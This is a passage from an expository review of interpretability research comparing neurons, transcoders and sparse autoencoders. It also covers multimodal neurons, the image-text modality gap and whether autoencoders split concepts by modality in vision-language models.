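The two measures can disagree because later layers don't use every part of a layer's output equally. An error in a direction they don't use makes the reconstruction worse without changing the predictions.

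To compare neurons with transcoders, Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons for each token, up to 128, and set the others to zero. Without correction, the neurons did worse than the transcoders on both reconstruction and KL divergence. On Gemma 3 4B, their reconstruction was worse than always using the layer's average output. They then trained a linear map for each layer to correct the output of the remaining neurons. With this correction, the neurons had a lower KL divergence than the transcoders on every model tested, but their reconstructions were still worse.

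The correction is a trained linear map, which complicates the claim that neurons need no extra training. The comparison also favors the neurons, because Shabalin and Piotrowski trained the map partly to lower the KL divergence, whereas a standard transcoder learns to match its own layer's output. Still, a linear map can only rearrange information that the remaining neurons already carry, so the result shows that a few dozen active neurons per layer contain most of what the model needs for its next prediction. It also shows that some of what transcoders reconstruct makes little difference to that prediction.

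Another test compares how the MLP and the transcoder respond to a slight change in the input. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, a transcoder for Gemma 3 4B scored about 0.3 at layer 22. Its neuron features alone scored about the same, and the other latents alone scored about 0.05. Shabalin and Piotrowski did not check whether the other latents matter more when the changes to the input or activations are large.

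Shabalin and Piotrowski's study of addition shows how hard it is to establish that latents don't matter. Earlier work had traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in one layer. Shabalin and Piotrowski found 87 latents in a transcoder that write to the same part of the layer's output. Removing all 87 reduced the model's accuracy on addition from 94 to 31 percent. Removing only the 63 that closely match neurons reduced it to 75 percent, and removing only the other 24 had no noticeable effect. They conclude that the 24 are an artefact of incomplete training. But if the 24 did nothing, removing the 63 should have reduced accuracy as much as removing all 87. The 24 may be a partial backup for the others, which is what the completeness score is meant to detect.

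### What transcoders find that neurons miss

Transcoders outperform neurons most clearly at detecting specific, rare patterns. Shabalin and Piotrowski collected 1,500 common word pairs, such as "social security" and "public health". For each pair, they searched the first six layers of Gemma 3 4B for the single unit that best distinguished texts with the pair from texts with only one of the words. They then checked whether the text that most strongly activates that unit contains the pair. It did for 75.6 percent of the pairs with transcoder latents and for none with neurons.

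Neurons could still help to detect the pairs, although no single neuron is dedicated to any one pair. A neuron whose strongest activations are on something else may respond slightly more to "social security" than to "social" followed by another word, and that difference is enough for a classifier.

The size of the advantage depends on the transcoder. With a Matryoshka transcoder on Qwen 3 4B, the figures were 21.7 percent for latents and 0.6 percent for neurons. With a plain Top-K transcoder on the same model, the figure for latents was only 2.6 percent. Shabalin and Piotrowski are also unsure whether the model itself uses units for such pairs or whether the transcoder builds them from information that the model handles differently.

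Shabalin and Piotrowski found that neurons match transcoder latents at their strongest activations but not across their full range. They showed a language model ten texts that activate one unit and ten that activate another, then asked it which unit a new text belonged to. Their finding also limits what the comparison of predictions can show, because that comparison kept only each layer's strongest activations.

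A transcoder can sometimes separate meanings that neurons mix. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", it activates three polysemantic neurons in layer 22 and no neuron dedicated to red. The transcoder has latents that each combine two to four neurons and respond specifically to red. A list of neurons would be accurate here, but the latents would make it much easier to see what the neurons do together.

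### Latents as detectors

If latents are the concepts that a model uses, they should also make it easier to detect those concepts from a few labelled examples. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* with probes, small classifiers that predict a property of a text from the model's activations. They used 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page or whether one sentence follows from another. For each task, they trained a probe on the latents, usually 16 or 128, whose average activations differed most between the two answers. They compared these probes with ordinary methods trained directly on the model's activations, including logistic regression, which predicts the answer from a weighted sum.

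A researcher wouldn't know in advance which method works best for a task, so Kantamneni and colleagues chose the one that did best on validation data. They did this first with the ordinary methods alone and then with the latent probes added, and compared the results on new examples. With plenty of data, the latent probes were chosen for 14 of the 113 tasks, but adding them slightly reduced average performance. Adding them also didn't meaningfully improve average performance when there were few examples or when one of the two answers was much more common than the other. When some training labels were wrong, or the test texts differed from the training texts, the latent probes generally did worse than logistic regression.

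In one case, the labels on latents did help show what had gone wrong. A probe for the phrase "living room" was supposed to work on texts in a different language. Of the eight latents it used, one responded to mentions of living rooms and another to objects and materials from scientific experiments. Keeping only the most relevant latent improved the probe slightly, but doing the same on another task made the probe worse.

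These results count against latents as ready-made detectors for the concepts people want to find. They are weaker evidence about the model's computation, because a probe can use information that the model never uses. Shabalin and Piotrowski later ran the same 113 tasks with neurons and transcoder latents, one unit at a time. On average, neurons did at least as well as transcoder latents in all eight models. This doesn't make neurons better units, because, as the word pairs show, a neuron can help predict a property even when its strongest activations are unrelated to that property.

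### Layers, models and tasks

Together, these studies show that neurons can sometimes be used to trace a language model's computation. The evidence is strongest for MLPs in the middle and later layers of models with up to 27 billion parameters, and for tasks such as verb agreement, simple factual questions and addition. In such cases it makes sense to try neurons first, since learning a dictionary takes more compute and its latents may change from one training run to the next. In early layers, and for rare combinations of words, transcoders can find patterns that no single neuron shows.

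The results don't transfer directly to the residual stream, which has no privileged basis, so researchers still have to find directions to explain the information there. It is also unclear whether the results hold in mixture-of-experts models, which contain many small MLPs and use only a few of them for each token. Most of the leading models with public weights now have this design. In a first test on one of them, Gemma 4 26B, the best neurons matched the word pair 20 percent of the time, compared with almost never in the ordinary models. This may mean that mixture-of-experts models have more specialized neurons, but Shabalin and Piotrowski call the evidence preliminary. They also worked mostly with English text, and neither they nor Arora and colleagues tested the neurons on images.

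## Evidence that pictures and words share internal concepts

Other researchers have looked for units that respond to both a picture and the matching word. For example, a unit might activate on photographs of baseballs and on the word "baseball". The unit shares the concept more fully if amplifying it also makes the model write about baseball after either kind of input. A unified concept set would require units like this to cover everything the model represents about images and text.

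### Neurons that respond to a subject and its written name

In 2005, neuroscientists reported human neurons that respond to photographs, drawings and the written name of a particular person, such as the actress Halle Berry. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) describes similar neurons in CLIP. One responds to photographs of Spider-Man in costume, comic-book drawings of him and pictures of the word "spider". Another responds to the color yellow and to the written words "yellow", "banana" and "lemon". By contrast, a neuron for human faces in an older image classifier barely responds to drawings of faces or to text.

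Goh and colleagues sampled 50 neurons from the last convolutional layer of CLIP's image encoder. They judged 76 percent of them interpretable and another 18 percent polysemantic. They also tested a few neurons across their full range of activations, since the images that activate a neuron most strongly can mislead. For a neuron that responds to Donald Trump, they collected about 650 images at different activation levels, and a person sorted them into categories without seeing the activations. Over 90 percent of the images that activated the neuron by more than 30 standard deviations were related to Trump. Images of people who had worked closely with him, such as Mike Pence, activated it more weakly.

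The same test gave a less clear result for a neuron that responds most strongly to the word "Ghana". Its strongest activations came from flags, country names and other national symbols, but its medium activations, which are far more common, were mostly related to ethnicity. So a written country name and a photograph of a person can activate this neuron for different reasons. As Goh and colleagues acknowledge, the test measures how often the concept is present when the neuron activates strongly, but not how often the neuron fails to activate when the concept is present.

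Single neurons also don't cover everything that CLIP recognizes. Most of the people it can identify have no neuron of their own, and a combination of neurons represents them. OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons*, a summary of the same research, reports that CLIP can often tell that a photograph shows San Francisco, and sometimes which neighborhood. The researchers searched for a "San Francisco" neuron and did not find one. The city didn't break down neatly into units such as "California" and "city" either. They suspect that CLIP represents it as a direction or in some more complicated way.

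A bigger problem with treating these neurons as shared between images and text is that they all belong to CLIP's image encoder, which receives the word "spider" as pixels in a picture. By the usual definition of a modality, the photograph and the picture of the word are both images. CLIP's text encoder is a separate network with its own neurons. The experiments show that the image encoder has learned to read, but they don't show that the text encoder has a Spider-Man neuron.

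The two encoders do meet at the end, where CLIP compares their embeddings. Goh and colleagues approximate this comparison as

score ≈ xᵀWt / (‖x‖ ‖t‖)

where x lists the activations of the image neurons, t is the text embedding and W is a fixed matrix. For any sentence, Wt gives a weight for every image neuron. The sentence "I feel bored" puts most of its weight on a neuron for "relaxed" and one for "grumpy", while "I feel jealous" combines "success" with "grumpy". To check the approximation, the researchers gave the image encoder a blank picture and raised the activation of the neuron with the largest weight. The score for the matching emotion word rose.

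This evidence links image neurons to real text, but not one to one. English has far more words for emotions than the image encoder has emotion neurons, so most of these words correspond to a mixture of neurons. If the image and text encoders share a set of concepts, those concepts probably don't correspond to single neurons.

### Attacks with written labels

If a written word activates the same neurons as the object it names, writing the word on a picture might change how a classifier labels it. Goh and colleagues tested this by printing a short text in eight fixed places on each of 1,000 photographs. They trained a linear classifier on CLIP's image neurons and counted an attack as successful if the text made the intended class the most likely one.

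| Text on the picture | Intended class | Pixels changed | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| "trash" | waste container | 7.6% | 95.4% |
| "shark" | great white shark | 8.3% | 62.2% |
| "meow" | Siamese cat | 8.4% | 46.5% |
| three dollar signs | piggy bank | 7.0% | 36.4% |

Without any text, the classifier labelled 74.2 percent of the photographs correctly.

The attacks with "meow" and the dollar signs are the most informative, because neither text names the class. The researchers found both attacks, along with the one using "trash", by looking for neurons that respond to particular texts. One neuron responds to piggy banks and also to "price", "cheap" and dollar signs. Dollar signs can make the classifier answer "piggy bank", which suggests that the text and the object affect it in similar ways.

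This is evidence of a shared effect, though only within the image encoder. It's weaker evidence about any single neuron than about the layer as a whole, because the printed text changes many activations at once and the experiment doesn't isolate the piggy-bank neuron's contribution. Removing that neuron and repeating the attack would be a more direct test.

Reading can also create false links between concepts. Goh and colleagues found one neuron that responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip. They suggest that these concepts overlap superficially, in their spelling, and that the neuron then generalizes from each of them. A concept list based on this neuron would have one entry for both images and written words, but that entry would cover several concepts.

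### Neurons that turn pictures into words

Generative models are a better test, because the same neurons process visual tokens and word tokens. *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2023) studies a model that combines BEIT, an image encoder trained on images alone, with GPT-J, a language model trained on text alone. Only the linear map between them was trained on images with captions. The map converts each of a picture's 196 patches into a vector of the length that GPT-J takes as input, and GPT-J writes a caption with its original weights.

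The map's converted patches don't resemble the embeddings of related words, so any translation of the picture into words has to happen inside GPT-J. Schwettmann and colleagues found the five vocabulary tokens closest to each converted patch and scored them with CLIPScore, which uses CLIP to measure how well a text matches a picture. The tokens scored 19.17, about the same as tokens chosen in the same way for random vectors (19.22) and well below nouns from human descriptions of the pictures (27.89).

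To find the neurons responsible, the researchers gave every MLP neuron a score for the first noun in the caption:

g = z × ∂y/∂z

Here z is the neuron's value at one image patch, just before the nonlinearity, and y is the model's score for the noun. If z is 2 and a small increase in z raises the score for "horse" by 0.3 per unit, then g is 2 × 0.3 = 0.6. If a neuron has a large value but doesn't affect the noun's score, its g is 0. The method roughly estimates the effect of removing a neuron, but it needs only one backward pass for all the neurons.

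The researchers then used each neuron's output weights to list the words it promotes. A neuron in layer 14 is active on the parts of pictures that show horses, and it promotes "horses", "racing", "ponies" and "ridden". Across 12 kinds of object, the areas that activated high-scoring neurons matched the object's outline better than the areas that activated random neurons in the same layers. In another test with ten classes of pictures, the neurons were more active on their own class than on the others.

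The word lists are often less precise than in the horse example. About half of the high-scoring neurons failed a simple filter requiring at least seven of their top ten tokens to be English words of three or more letters. For one picture, the high-scoring neurons promoted words for birds, aircraft, boats, whales and islands, though the picture probably didn't contain all of these. Many of these neurons seem to pass on a broad association, and the caption depends on how they combine.

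Removing the 6,400 highest-scoring neurons, about 1.4 percent of GPT-J's roughly 459,000 MLP neurons, reduced the probability of the noun by 80 percent on average, while removing 6,400 random neurons from the same layers had little effect. But random neurons are a weak comparison, because several high-scoring neurons appear for many unrelated pictures and promote only word fragments and punctuation, so removing them may damage captions in general. Comparing the effect with that of removing neurons that score highly for a different picture would be more convincing.

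These results are good evidence that visual content reaches neurons whose output weights were learned from text alone. An MLP neuron always adds the same direction to the residual stream, scaled by its activation, so the horse neuron directly promotes the same words whether a picture or a sentence activates it. Later layers could use that contribution differently. The experiments start from pictures, so they don't establish that sentences about horses activate the horse neuron. This is plausible because GPT-J learned the neuron from text, but the list of words a neuron promotes doesn't show what activates it.

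Pan, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Finding and Editing Multi-Modal Neurons in Pre-Trained Transformer*, looked for such neurons in LLaVA and in InstructBLIP, another generative VLM. They measured each neuron at the point where the model is about to write a noun:

s = a × (w · u)

where a is the neuron's activation, w is its vector of output weights and u is the vector that the model uses to score the noun. With an activation of 3 and a dot product of 0.5, the neuron adds 1.5 to the noun's score, if one ignores its effects through later layers.

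For a photograph of a church, the LLaVA neuron ranked highest by the newer score promoted "church", "churches" and the German "Kirche". For the same photograph, Schwettmann and colleagues' method picked neurons that promoted unrelated words. The newer score directly favors neurons that promote the noun, which makes this comparison less decisive. A neuron could promote "church" whenever the model is about to write that word, regardless of how the model arrived at it.

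Pan and colleagues therefore also checked where in the picture the neurons were active. In LLaVA, the activations were concentrated on the region that the noun describes. The selected neurons were also fairly stable, since across five pictures that share a noun, more than 20 percent of the top 100 neurons were the same in LLaVA, and usually more than 40 percent in InstructBLIP.

In one experiment, Pan and colleagues adjusted the output weights of the neurons for "cat" to favor another word. Before the edit, InstructBLIP described a picture as "a white cat sleeping in a tree". Afterward, it described a white monkey or a white clock sleeping in the tree, depending on the word chosen. Clocks don't sleep, so the model seems to have kept some of what it recognized in the picture and changed only the name. In other cases the rest of the caption changed too, as when a white iPhone was "sitting on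 a tree stump".

An edit made with one photograph of a bird carried over to another bird photograph, but did not change the caption of a river without birds. So these neurons have a specific effect on how the model names what is in a picture. It is not yet known whether they have the same effect when the model answers a question without a picture, but this would be easy to test with the same edited model.

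### Latents for prose and drawings

There is similar evidence for distributed features. Templeton and colleagues' dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet learned from text alone, but some of the latents also responded to images. The match must therefore come from the model, which represents some images and the corresponding text along the same directions.

A dictionary like this cannot supply a complete shared list of concepts, though. There is no reason to expect it to contain a latent for something the model represents only when processing images, such as a texture that people rarely write about. An image can also activate the right latent while the dictionary leaves most of the image's activation vector unexplained.

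In *Visual Features Across Modalities* (Tarng, Goel and Kauvar, 2025), researchers at Anthropic tested latents in several Claude models on drawings made of text. The drawings were in ASCII art, which builds pictures from keyboard characters, and SVG, a code that describes a drawing as shapes with positions and colors. The researchers removed all comments that might identify the drawing. One latent responds to descriptions of eyes in several languages, to the "@" signs that represent eyes in an ASCII face, and to the code for the eyes in an SVG face.

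The latent's activation depends on context as well as the symbol. An "@" by itself doesn't activate it, and neither does an SVG circle unless the circle for the face comes first. In a person's drawing of a dog, the code for the nose came before the code for the eyes, and no nose latent activated. Moving the nose after the eyes made one activate. Context can also mislead the model. After the dog's mouth was moved away from its eyes in the code, the mouth latent activated most on the dog's red collar.

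Tarng and colleagues then tested whether latents they had found in plain sentences could change a drawing. They gave a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 the code for a smiley face and asked for a similar one. When they steered against a latent that promotes the word "smile", the model drew a frown, and at half the strength it drew a straight mouth. Steering against the same latent also turned an ASCII smile into a frown. Amplifying a latent for "cat" added ears and whiskers to the face.

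This is unusually direct evidence that one latent can have the same effect in different formats, since the researchers found the latent in prose and used it to change a drawing. But every input was text, in the form of characters and code rather than pixels, so the experiment avoids the main difficulty in a VLM, where images arrive as vectors from another network. Tarng and colleagues present the work as preliminary and show selected examples without counting how many latents behave this way.

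### Models trained separately

The matches described so far occur within a single model or within a system trained to connect images with text. A vision model and a language model trained separately have no units in common, but they might still arrange their concepts in similar ways. Li, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues (2024) tested this with 14 vision models and 14 language models in *Do Vision and Language Models Share Concepts?*

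They represented each concept in a vision model by averaging its vectors for many pictures, and in a language model by averaging its vectors for the word in many Wikipedia sentences. Then they looked for a rotation, possibly with a reflection, that moves the picture vectors as close as possible to the word vectors:

minimize ‖RA − B‖, subject to RᵀR = I

The columns of A are the picture vectors, and the columns of B are the matching word vectors. The condition on R prevents it from stretching or bending the space, so all distances between concepts stay the same.

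A small example shows why this test is demanding. Suppose a vision model represents "dog" as (1, 0), "wolf" as (0.8, 0.6) and "bus" as (−1, 0), and a language model represents "dog" as (0, 1) and "wolf" as (−0.6, 0.8). Rotating the vision model's vectors 90 degrees counterclockwise maps "dog" and "wolf" onto their word vectors and moves "bus" to (0, −1). If the language model's vector for "bus" is near that point, the two models represent buses in a similar relation to dogs and wolves, even though the rotation was found using only "dog" and "wolf".

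Li and colleagues fitted the rotation on 70 percent of the concepts and tested it on the rest. For each test concept, they ranked 79,059 words and phrases by their closeness to the rotated picture vector. With the best pairs of models, a correct name was among the nearest 100 for about 64 percent of concepts. Random guessing would achieve 0.15 percent. Matching pictures only to the length and frequency of words achieved 0.6 percent, so those properties don't explain the result. Within each family, larger language models matched the vision models better.

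However, being among the nearest 100 is a loose standard. At most about one in five concepts had a correct name among the nearest ten. For pictures of the royal palm, the list included "royal palm", but also "palais", "palazzo" and "palmtop". Some of these neighbors seem to reflect how a language model represents spelling rather than anything in the pictures. A match by this standard usually means the rotation found the right region of the word space, but not necessarily the exact concept.

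The vision models may not be fully independent of language either. Of the three families, ResNet models, which learn to sort pictures into categories that people have named, matched the language models best. MAE models, which learn to fill in hidden parts of pictures without labels, matched worst. Li and colleagues excluded the categories the vision models had trained on, but labels can still affect how a model arranges other pictures. Labels probably don't explain the whole match, since even the smallest language models generally scored far above the baselines.

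Li and colleagues conclude that language models partly converge on the geometry of vision models, and note that Huh and colleagues proposed a similar hypothesis in 2024. This claim is about relations between concepts, so it could be true even if the two models had no interchangeable units. A rotation preserves distances but mixes the coordinates, so a neuron in one model generally corresponds to a mixture of neurons in the other. Finding the rotation also requires thousands of matched pairs, and averaging over many pictures removes the details particular to each one. A model needs those details to describe a specific photograph, and some of them may have no counterpart among the words.

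## Why images and text activate different features

Li and colleagues' rotation moves many concepts close to the right words, but a unified concept set must do more. Each entry must mean the same thing for images as for text. A latent that responds to photographs of baseballs and to the word "rain" fails, even if it never responds to anything else. A few entries at a time must also be enough to reconstruct image and text activations accurately. *SCoCCA* (2026) describes both reconstruction and sparsity as desirable in any decomposition into concepts. Finally, the set must cover what each modality contains, including details that people rarely write about and statements that nobody could photograph.

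A method can easily meet some of these requirements by giving up the others. Two separate dictionaries can reconstruct images and text very well without sharing any entries. A list of a hundred everyday nouns might have the same meanings in both modalities but would leave most of a photograph unexplained.

### The modality gap

Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found in *Mind the Gap* that photographs and captions occupy completely separate regions of CLIP's shared space, even though training pulls each photograph towards its own caption. For 5,000 captioned photographs, the distance between CLIP's average image embedding and average text embedding was 0.82. Every CLIP embedding has length 1, so no two can be more than 2 apart. Models that pair text with videos or medical images have a similar gap.

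The gap between image and text embeddings appears even in models with random weights, before any training, so the differences between pictures and sentences may not fully explain it. Liang and colleagues trace the gap to what they call the cone effect, in which a single encoder's embeddings all point in roughly similar directions. The average cosine similarity between two embeddings was 0.56 in a trained image classifier and 0.99 in an untrained one.

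Nonlinear steps contribute a lot to this effect. For example, (1, −1) and (−1, 1) point in opposite directions, but ReLU turns them into (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are perpendicular. Networks without nonlinear steps showed little cone effect. The researchers also ran the same data through 25 copies of one model, each with different random weights, and each copy's embeddings formed a distinct cone. The embeddings from CLIP's two encoders would therefore be separate before training, even if both encoders processed the same pictures.

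Training could still close the gap, but CLIP's loss works against this. Before comparing captions, the loss divides each cosine similarity by a number called the temperature, τ, which ends up at 1/100 in CLIP. If an image has only one wrong caption to compete with the right one, its loss is

loss = ln(1 + e^(d/τ))

where d is the wrong caption's similarity minus the right caption's. Suppose the gap lies along a single coordinate, with images at 0.41 and texts at −0.41. Moving both to zero, and then restoring every vector to length 1, makes all differences between similarities about 1.2 times larger. If the wrong caption was ahead by 0.05, it is now ahead by 0.06, and the loss rises from 5 to 6. If the right caption was ahead by 0.05, the loss falls by only 0.004. So a few confusing pairs can make closing the gap too costly. With a temperature of 1, the increase and the decrease are both about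 0.005, and closing the gap pays off as long as the model gets most pairs right.

Liang and colleagues' experiments fit this account. At CLIP's own temperature, moving the image and text embeddings towards each other raised the loss. This effect gradually disappeared at higher temperatures, and further training at a high temperature greatly reduced or closed the gap. In a small simulation with six image-text pairs, closing the gap raised the loss only when two of the pairs were mismatched.

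They also trained two versions of CLIP from scratch to separate the effect of the starting weights from that of training. The ordinary version started with a gap of 1.19 and ended with 1.30. For the other, they rotated the text embeddings close to the image embeddings, which reduced the starting gap to 0.04. Training widened it to 0.75, or 57 percent of the gap in the ordinary version. The starting weights and training therefore both contribute to the gap, at least in models trained on this fairly small data set.

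Researchers still disagree about the causes. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) lists several other proposals, including too little training and captions that omit much of what their images contain. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) reports that a gap still appeared in an idealized experiment that removed the cone effect and other suspected causes. This is evidence that contrastive training can produce a gap by itself. *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) reports that CLIP-type models often still have a pronounced gap.

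An autoencoder can correct for a constant offset between image and text embeddings by subtracting each modality's average before encoding and adding it back afterwards. But Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings*, found that the averages account for most of the gap without fully explaining how the two sets of embeddings differ. Changing CLIP's embeddings to close the gap would mean explaining a slightly different model, and it could lower the model's accuracy. Liang and colleagues improved CLIP's accuracy on satellite photographs from 54.1 to 56.5 percent by making the gap smaller, but on a set of everyday objects they got the best accuracy by making it larger.

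### The modality split

The gap concerns whole embeddings. In *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025) used sparse autoencoders to break these embeddings into parts. They studied four models, CLIP, the similar SigLIP and SigLIP2, and AIMv2, which learns by predicting the next piece of its input. For each model, they computed 600,000 embeddings from COCO, a collection of captioned photographs, and trained dictionaries of 4,096 latents on images and text together. Their autoencoders use a variant of Top-K that sets the number of active latents for a whole batch, so some inputs can use more latents than others.

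To find out which modality a latent serves, they give it a modality score:

modality score = average activation on images / (average activation on images + average activation on text)

A latent that averages 0.9 on images and 0.1 on text scores 0.9. A score near 1 means the latent activates mainly on images, near 0 mainly on text, and near 0.5 about equally on both.

In all four models, the scores cluster at 0 and 1. Some latents score around 0.5, but they activate weakly or rarely. When Papadimitriou and colleagues weighted each latent by its average activation, almost all of the weight was on latents that activate for a single modality. A photograph of a surfboard and the caption "a surfboard on the beach" would therefore share almost no active latents, even though the model was trained to bring their embeddings together.

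To test whether these latents mostly encode the type of input, image or text, the researchers projected every embedding onto each latent's direction and measured how accurately the result separated images from text. An accuracy of 1 means that the direction separates them perfectly. An accuracy of 0.5 is no better than chance, and means that the direction is nearly perpendicular to the ones that distinguish images from text. Many of the most active latents had accuracies near 1, but a substantial number were close to 0.5, especially in CLIP and AIMv2.

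A latent can activate only on images even though its direction barely distinguishes images from text. Papadimitriou and colleagues attribute this to the sparsity rule, which turns small differences into all-or-nothing ones. Suppose a latent for baseballs scores 0.31 on a photograph and 0.29 on its caption, and the cut-off for staying active is 0.30. The latent is then active for the photograph and exactly zero for the caption. If images regularly score slightly higher, the latent will seem to respond only to images. The encoder may also contribute to the split. The test used only the directions in the dictionary, so the encoder's weights could depend much more on modality.

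Papadimitriou and colleagues argue that latents for different modalities can still work together, and they measure this with a bridge score. For an image latent i and a text latent j,

bridge score = (average of zᵢ × zⱼ over matching image-text pairs) × (dᵢ · dⱼ)

where zᵢ is the activation of latent i on the image, zⱼ is the activation of latent j on its caption, and dᵢ and dⱼ are their directions in the dictionary. If the activations have an average product of 3 and the directions have a dot product of 0.4, the bridge score is 1.2. If the directions are perpendicular, the score is 0, however often the two latents activate together.

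High scores do connect related latents. For example, one image latent for surfboards is linked to a group of text latents for related descriptions. Such links help explain how CLIP can match images with captions when the dictionary has so few shared latents. But they connect several loosely related entries instead of providing one entry with one meaning. The score also favors common latents, since a latent active on nearly every photograph and one active on nearly every caption will have a high average product whatever they represent.

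The dictionaries also have to be stable for these results to describe the model. Papadimitriou and colleagues trained five dictionaries on SigLIP2 from different random starting weights, matched their latents as closely as possible, and averaged the similarity of the paired directions. Identical dictionaries would score 1. The average was 0.16 over all 4,096 latents, but 0.92 over the 512 most used latents in each dictionary, which account for about 99 percent of all activation.

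The rare latents may still be meaningful. Common ones include "red" and "two women", while some rare ones respond to yaks or Valentine's Day hearts. A dictionary loses little accuracy by leaving out a rare concept like yaks, so training doesn't reliably find such concepts. This is a problem for building a complete list of concepts, because most of its entries would be rare.

The split doesn't seem to come from an unbalanced mix of data. When the researchers varied the mix from five images for every text to five texts for every image, the number of latents for each modality changed, but the most used latents stayed much the same. The method therefore gives consistent results, but the split could still come from the autoencoder rather than the model, since an autoencoder with a built-in tendency to split concepts would do so every time.

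### Does the split come from the autoencoder?

An autoencoder might learn separate features for images and text because this can reduce the number of active latents. Suppose an activation vector has two coordinates. The first is positive for images and negative for text, and the second measures how much the input has to do with baseball. A photograph of a baseball gives (3, 1), and its caption gives (−3, 1). A dictionary with separate latents for "baseball in a picture" and "baseball in text" can rebuild each vector with one active latent, while a dictionary with the latents "picture", "text" and "baseball" needs two. Both rebuild the vectors perfectly, but training favors the split dictionary if it rewards sparsity strongly enough.

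The shared dictionary has the advantage of being smaller, since it needs 1,002 latents for a thousand concepts instead of 2,000. Which solution training finds will therefore depend on how many latents the researcher allows the autoencoder in total and how many it can have active at once.

Kaushik, Barch and Fanelli (2026), in *Decomposing multimodal embedding spaces with group-sparse autoencoders*, prove that a split dictionary is never the only possibility when matching images and texts have similar embeddings. If a split dictionary can rebuild each embedding with K active latents, another dictionary can do so with K + 1, and every image then shares at least one active latent with its caption. They conclude that the split arises partly because autoencoders are trained only to reconstruct. But the theorem allows the new dictionary one extra latent for every image-text pair. With 300,000 pairs,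 that could mean 300,000 new latents, many of them useful for only one photograph and its caption, so the proof doesn't show that a short list of general shared concepts exists.

Better evidence comes from changing how the autoencoder chooses its latents. An ordinary encoder scores all latents at once, using the whole activation vector. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa et al., 2025) uses matching pursuit, an older technique that chooses latents one at a time. The encoder finds the latent whose direction best matches the vector, subtracts that latent's contribution, and does the same with the remainder for a fixed number of steps.

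The baseball example shows how matching pursuit could help. Suppose the dictionary's baseball direction leans slightly towards images, as (0.28, 0.96). If an ordinary encoder scores the latent along this direction, the photograph gets 0.84 + 0.96 = 1.80 and the caption gets −0.84 + 0.96 = 0.12, so the baseball latent will probably be active only for the photograph. With matching pursuit, the encoder first selects "picture" for the photograph and "text" for the caption, which each score 3. Subtracting these leaves (0, 1) in both cases, so the baseball latent scores 0.96 on both.

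Costa and colleagues compared the methods on CLIP, using equal numbers of COCO images and captions. With ordinary autoencoders, the modality scores clustered near 0 and 1, as Papadimitriou and colleagues had found. With matching pursuit, the scores were spread much more evenly, and many latents responded to both modalities. The results for SigLIP, SigLIP2 and AIMv2 were similar. Both methods used the same embeddings, so the difference must come from the autoencoder.

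The reason for the improvement is less certain. Costa and colleagues hypothesize that, as in the baseball example, removing modality-specific information leaves behind what the modalities share. The procedure doesn't guarantee this result. If the dictionary contained a latent for "baseball in a picture" pointing exactly along (3, 1), matching pursuit would choose it first, because it matches the photograph better than "picture" does. A modality score near 0.5 also doesn't show that a latent has one meaning, because a latent that responds equally to photographs of buses and to the word "Tuesday" would get the same score as one that responds equally to photographs of buses and to the word "bus".

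Dhimoïla and colleagues tested the recovery of shared concepts on artificial data with known concepts. They compared a matching-pursuit autoencoder with a version whose training also rewarded similar latents for matching images and texts. When each shared concept had the same direction in both modalities, the original version's latent activations matched those of the true concepts poorly, with a score of 0.29. The extra reward raised the score to 0.52. So matching pursuit alone may not be enough, and even the improved version recovered the concepts only partially. When the directions differed between modalities, both versions scored about 0.82, so the reward didn't seem to create shared concepts that weren't there.

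Dhimoïla and colleagues applied the improved autoencoder to CLIP and similar models and reached a different conclusion from Papadimitriou and colleagues. They attribute the models' ability to match images with text entirely to latents that serve both modalities, rather than to bridges between latents that each serve one. When they removed the latents that serve only one modality, the gap collapsed and performance did not suffer. This suggests that the shared part of these embeddings is enough for matching images with captions. The removed latents may still be important, because matching a photograph with its caption requires only what the two have in common.

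The modality gap is clearly in the model, since one can measure it without an autoencoder. The nearly complete split between image and text latents comes at least partly from the autoencoder. Some of the split may still come from the model, since a model can use different directions for the same concept in images and text, as *Same Concept, Different Directions* (2026) assumes.

### Words and image patches

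Most of this evidence comes from models that compress a whole photograph or caption into one embedding. Inside a generative VLM, an autoencoder receives a separate activation vector for each text token and each image patch. Many text tokens have a fairly definite meaning because written sentences are already divided into words, but image patches follow a regular grid, regardless of what is in the photograph. One patch may contain half an ear and some grass, while a single dog covers dozens of patches.

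Liao, Yang and Wei (2026), in *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, studied four layers of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They trained one autoencoder on image patches and text tokens together, and found latents whose activations spread from one object to another. For example, a latent active on a hat was also active on parts of the wearer's black suit, probably because the colors were similar.

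They measured this with a monosemanticity score, which reflects how similar the inputs that activate a latent are when embedded by a separate model, SigLIP2. At layer 15, latents that responded to both modalities averaged 0.492 for images and 0.869 for text. Liao and colleagues conclude that autoencoders have more trouble learning clean concepts from images than from text. That is plausible, but the two numbers aren't directly comparable. Because of the cone effect, even unrelated texts can have similar embeddings. If SigLIP2 generally places texts closer together than images, text will score higher regardless of how clean the latents are.

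Their remedy, S2AE (for "structured sparse autoencoder"), groups the patches into regions before training the autoencoder. Two patches count as close if they are near each other in the image and the model's attention, averaged over all layers, links them strongly. A clustering algorithm then merges the closest patches step by step.

S2AE adds two training penalties that depend mainly on which patches activate a latent rather than how strongly. The first discourages a latent from activating in many regions. For each region, it takes the square root of the number of patches that activate the latent, then adds these values up and squares the sum. Four active patches in one region give a penalty of (√4)² = 4, while four spread across four regions give (1 + 1 + 1 + 1)² = 16. The second penalty encourages the patches within a region to use the same latents. If four patches in a region all activate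 one latent, the penalty is √4 = 2, but if each activates a different one, the penalty is 4.

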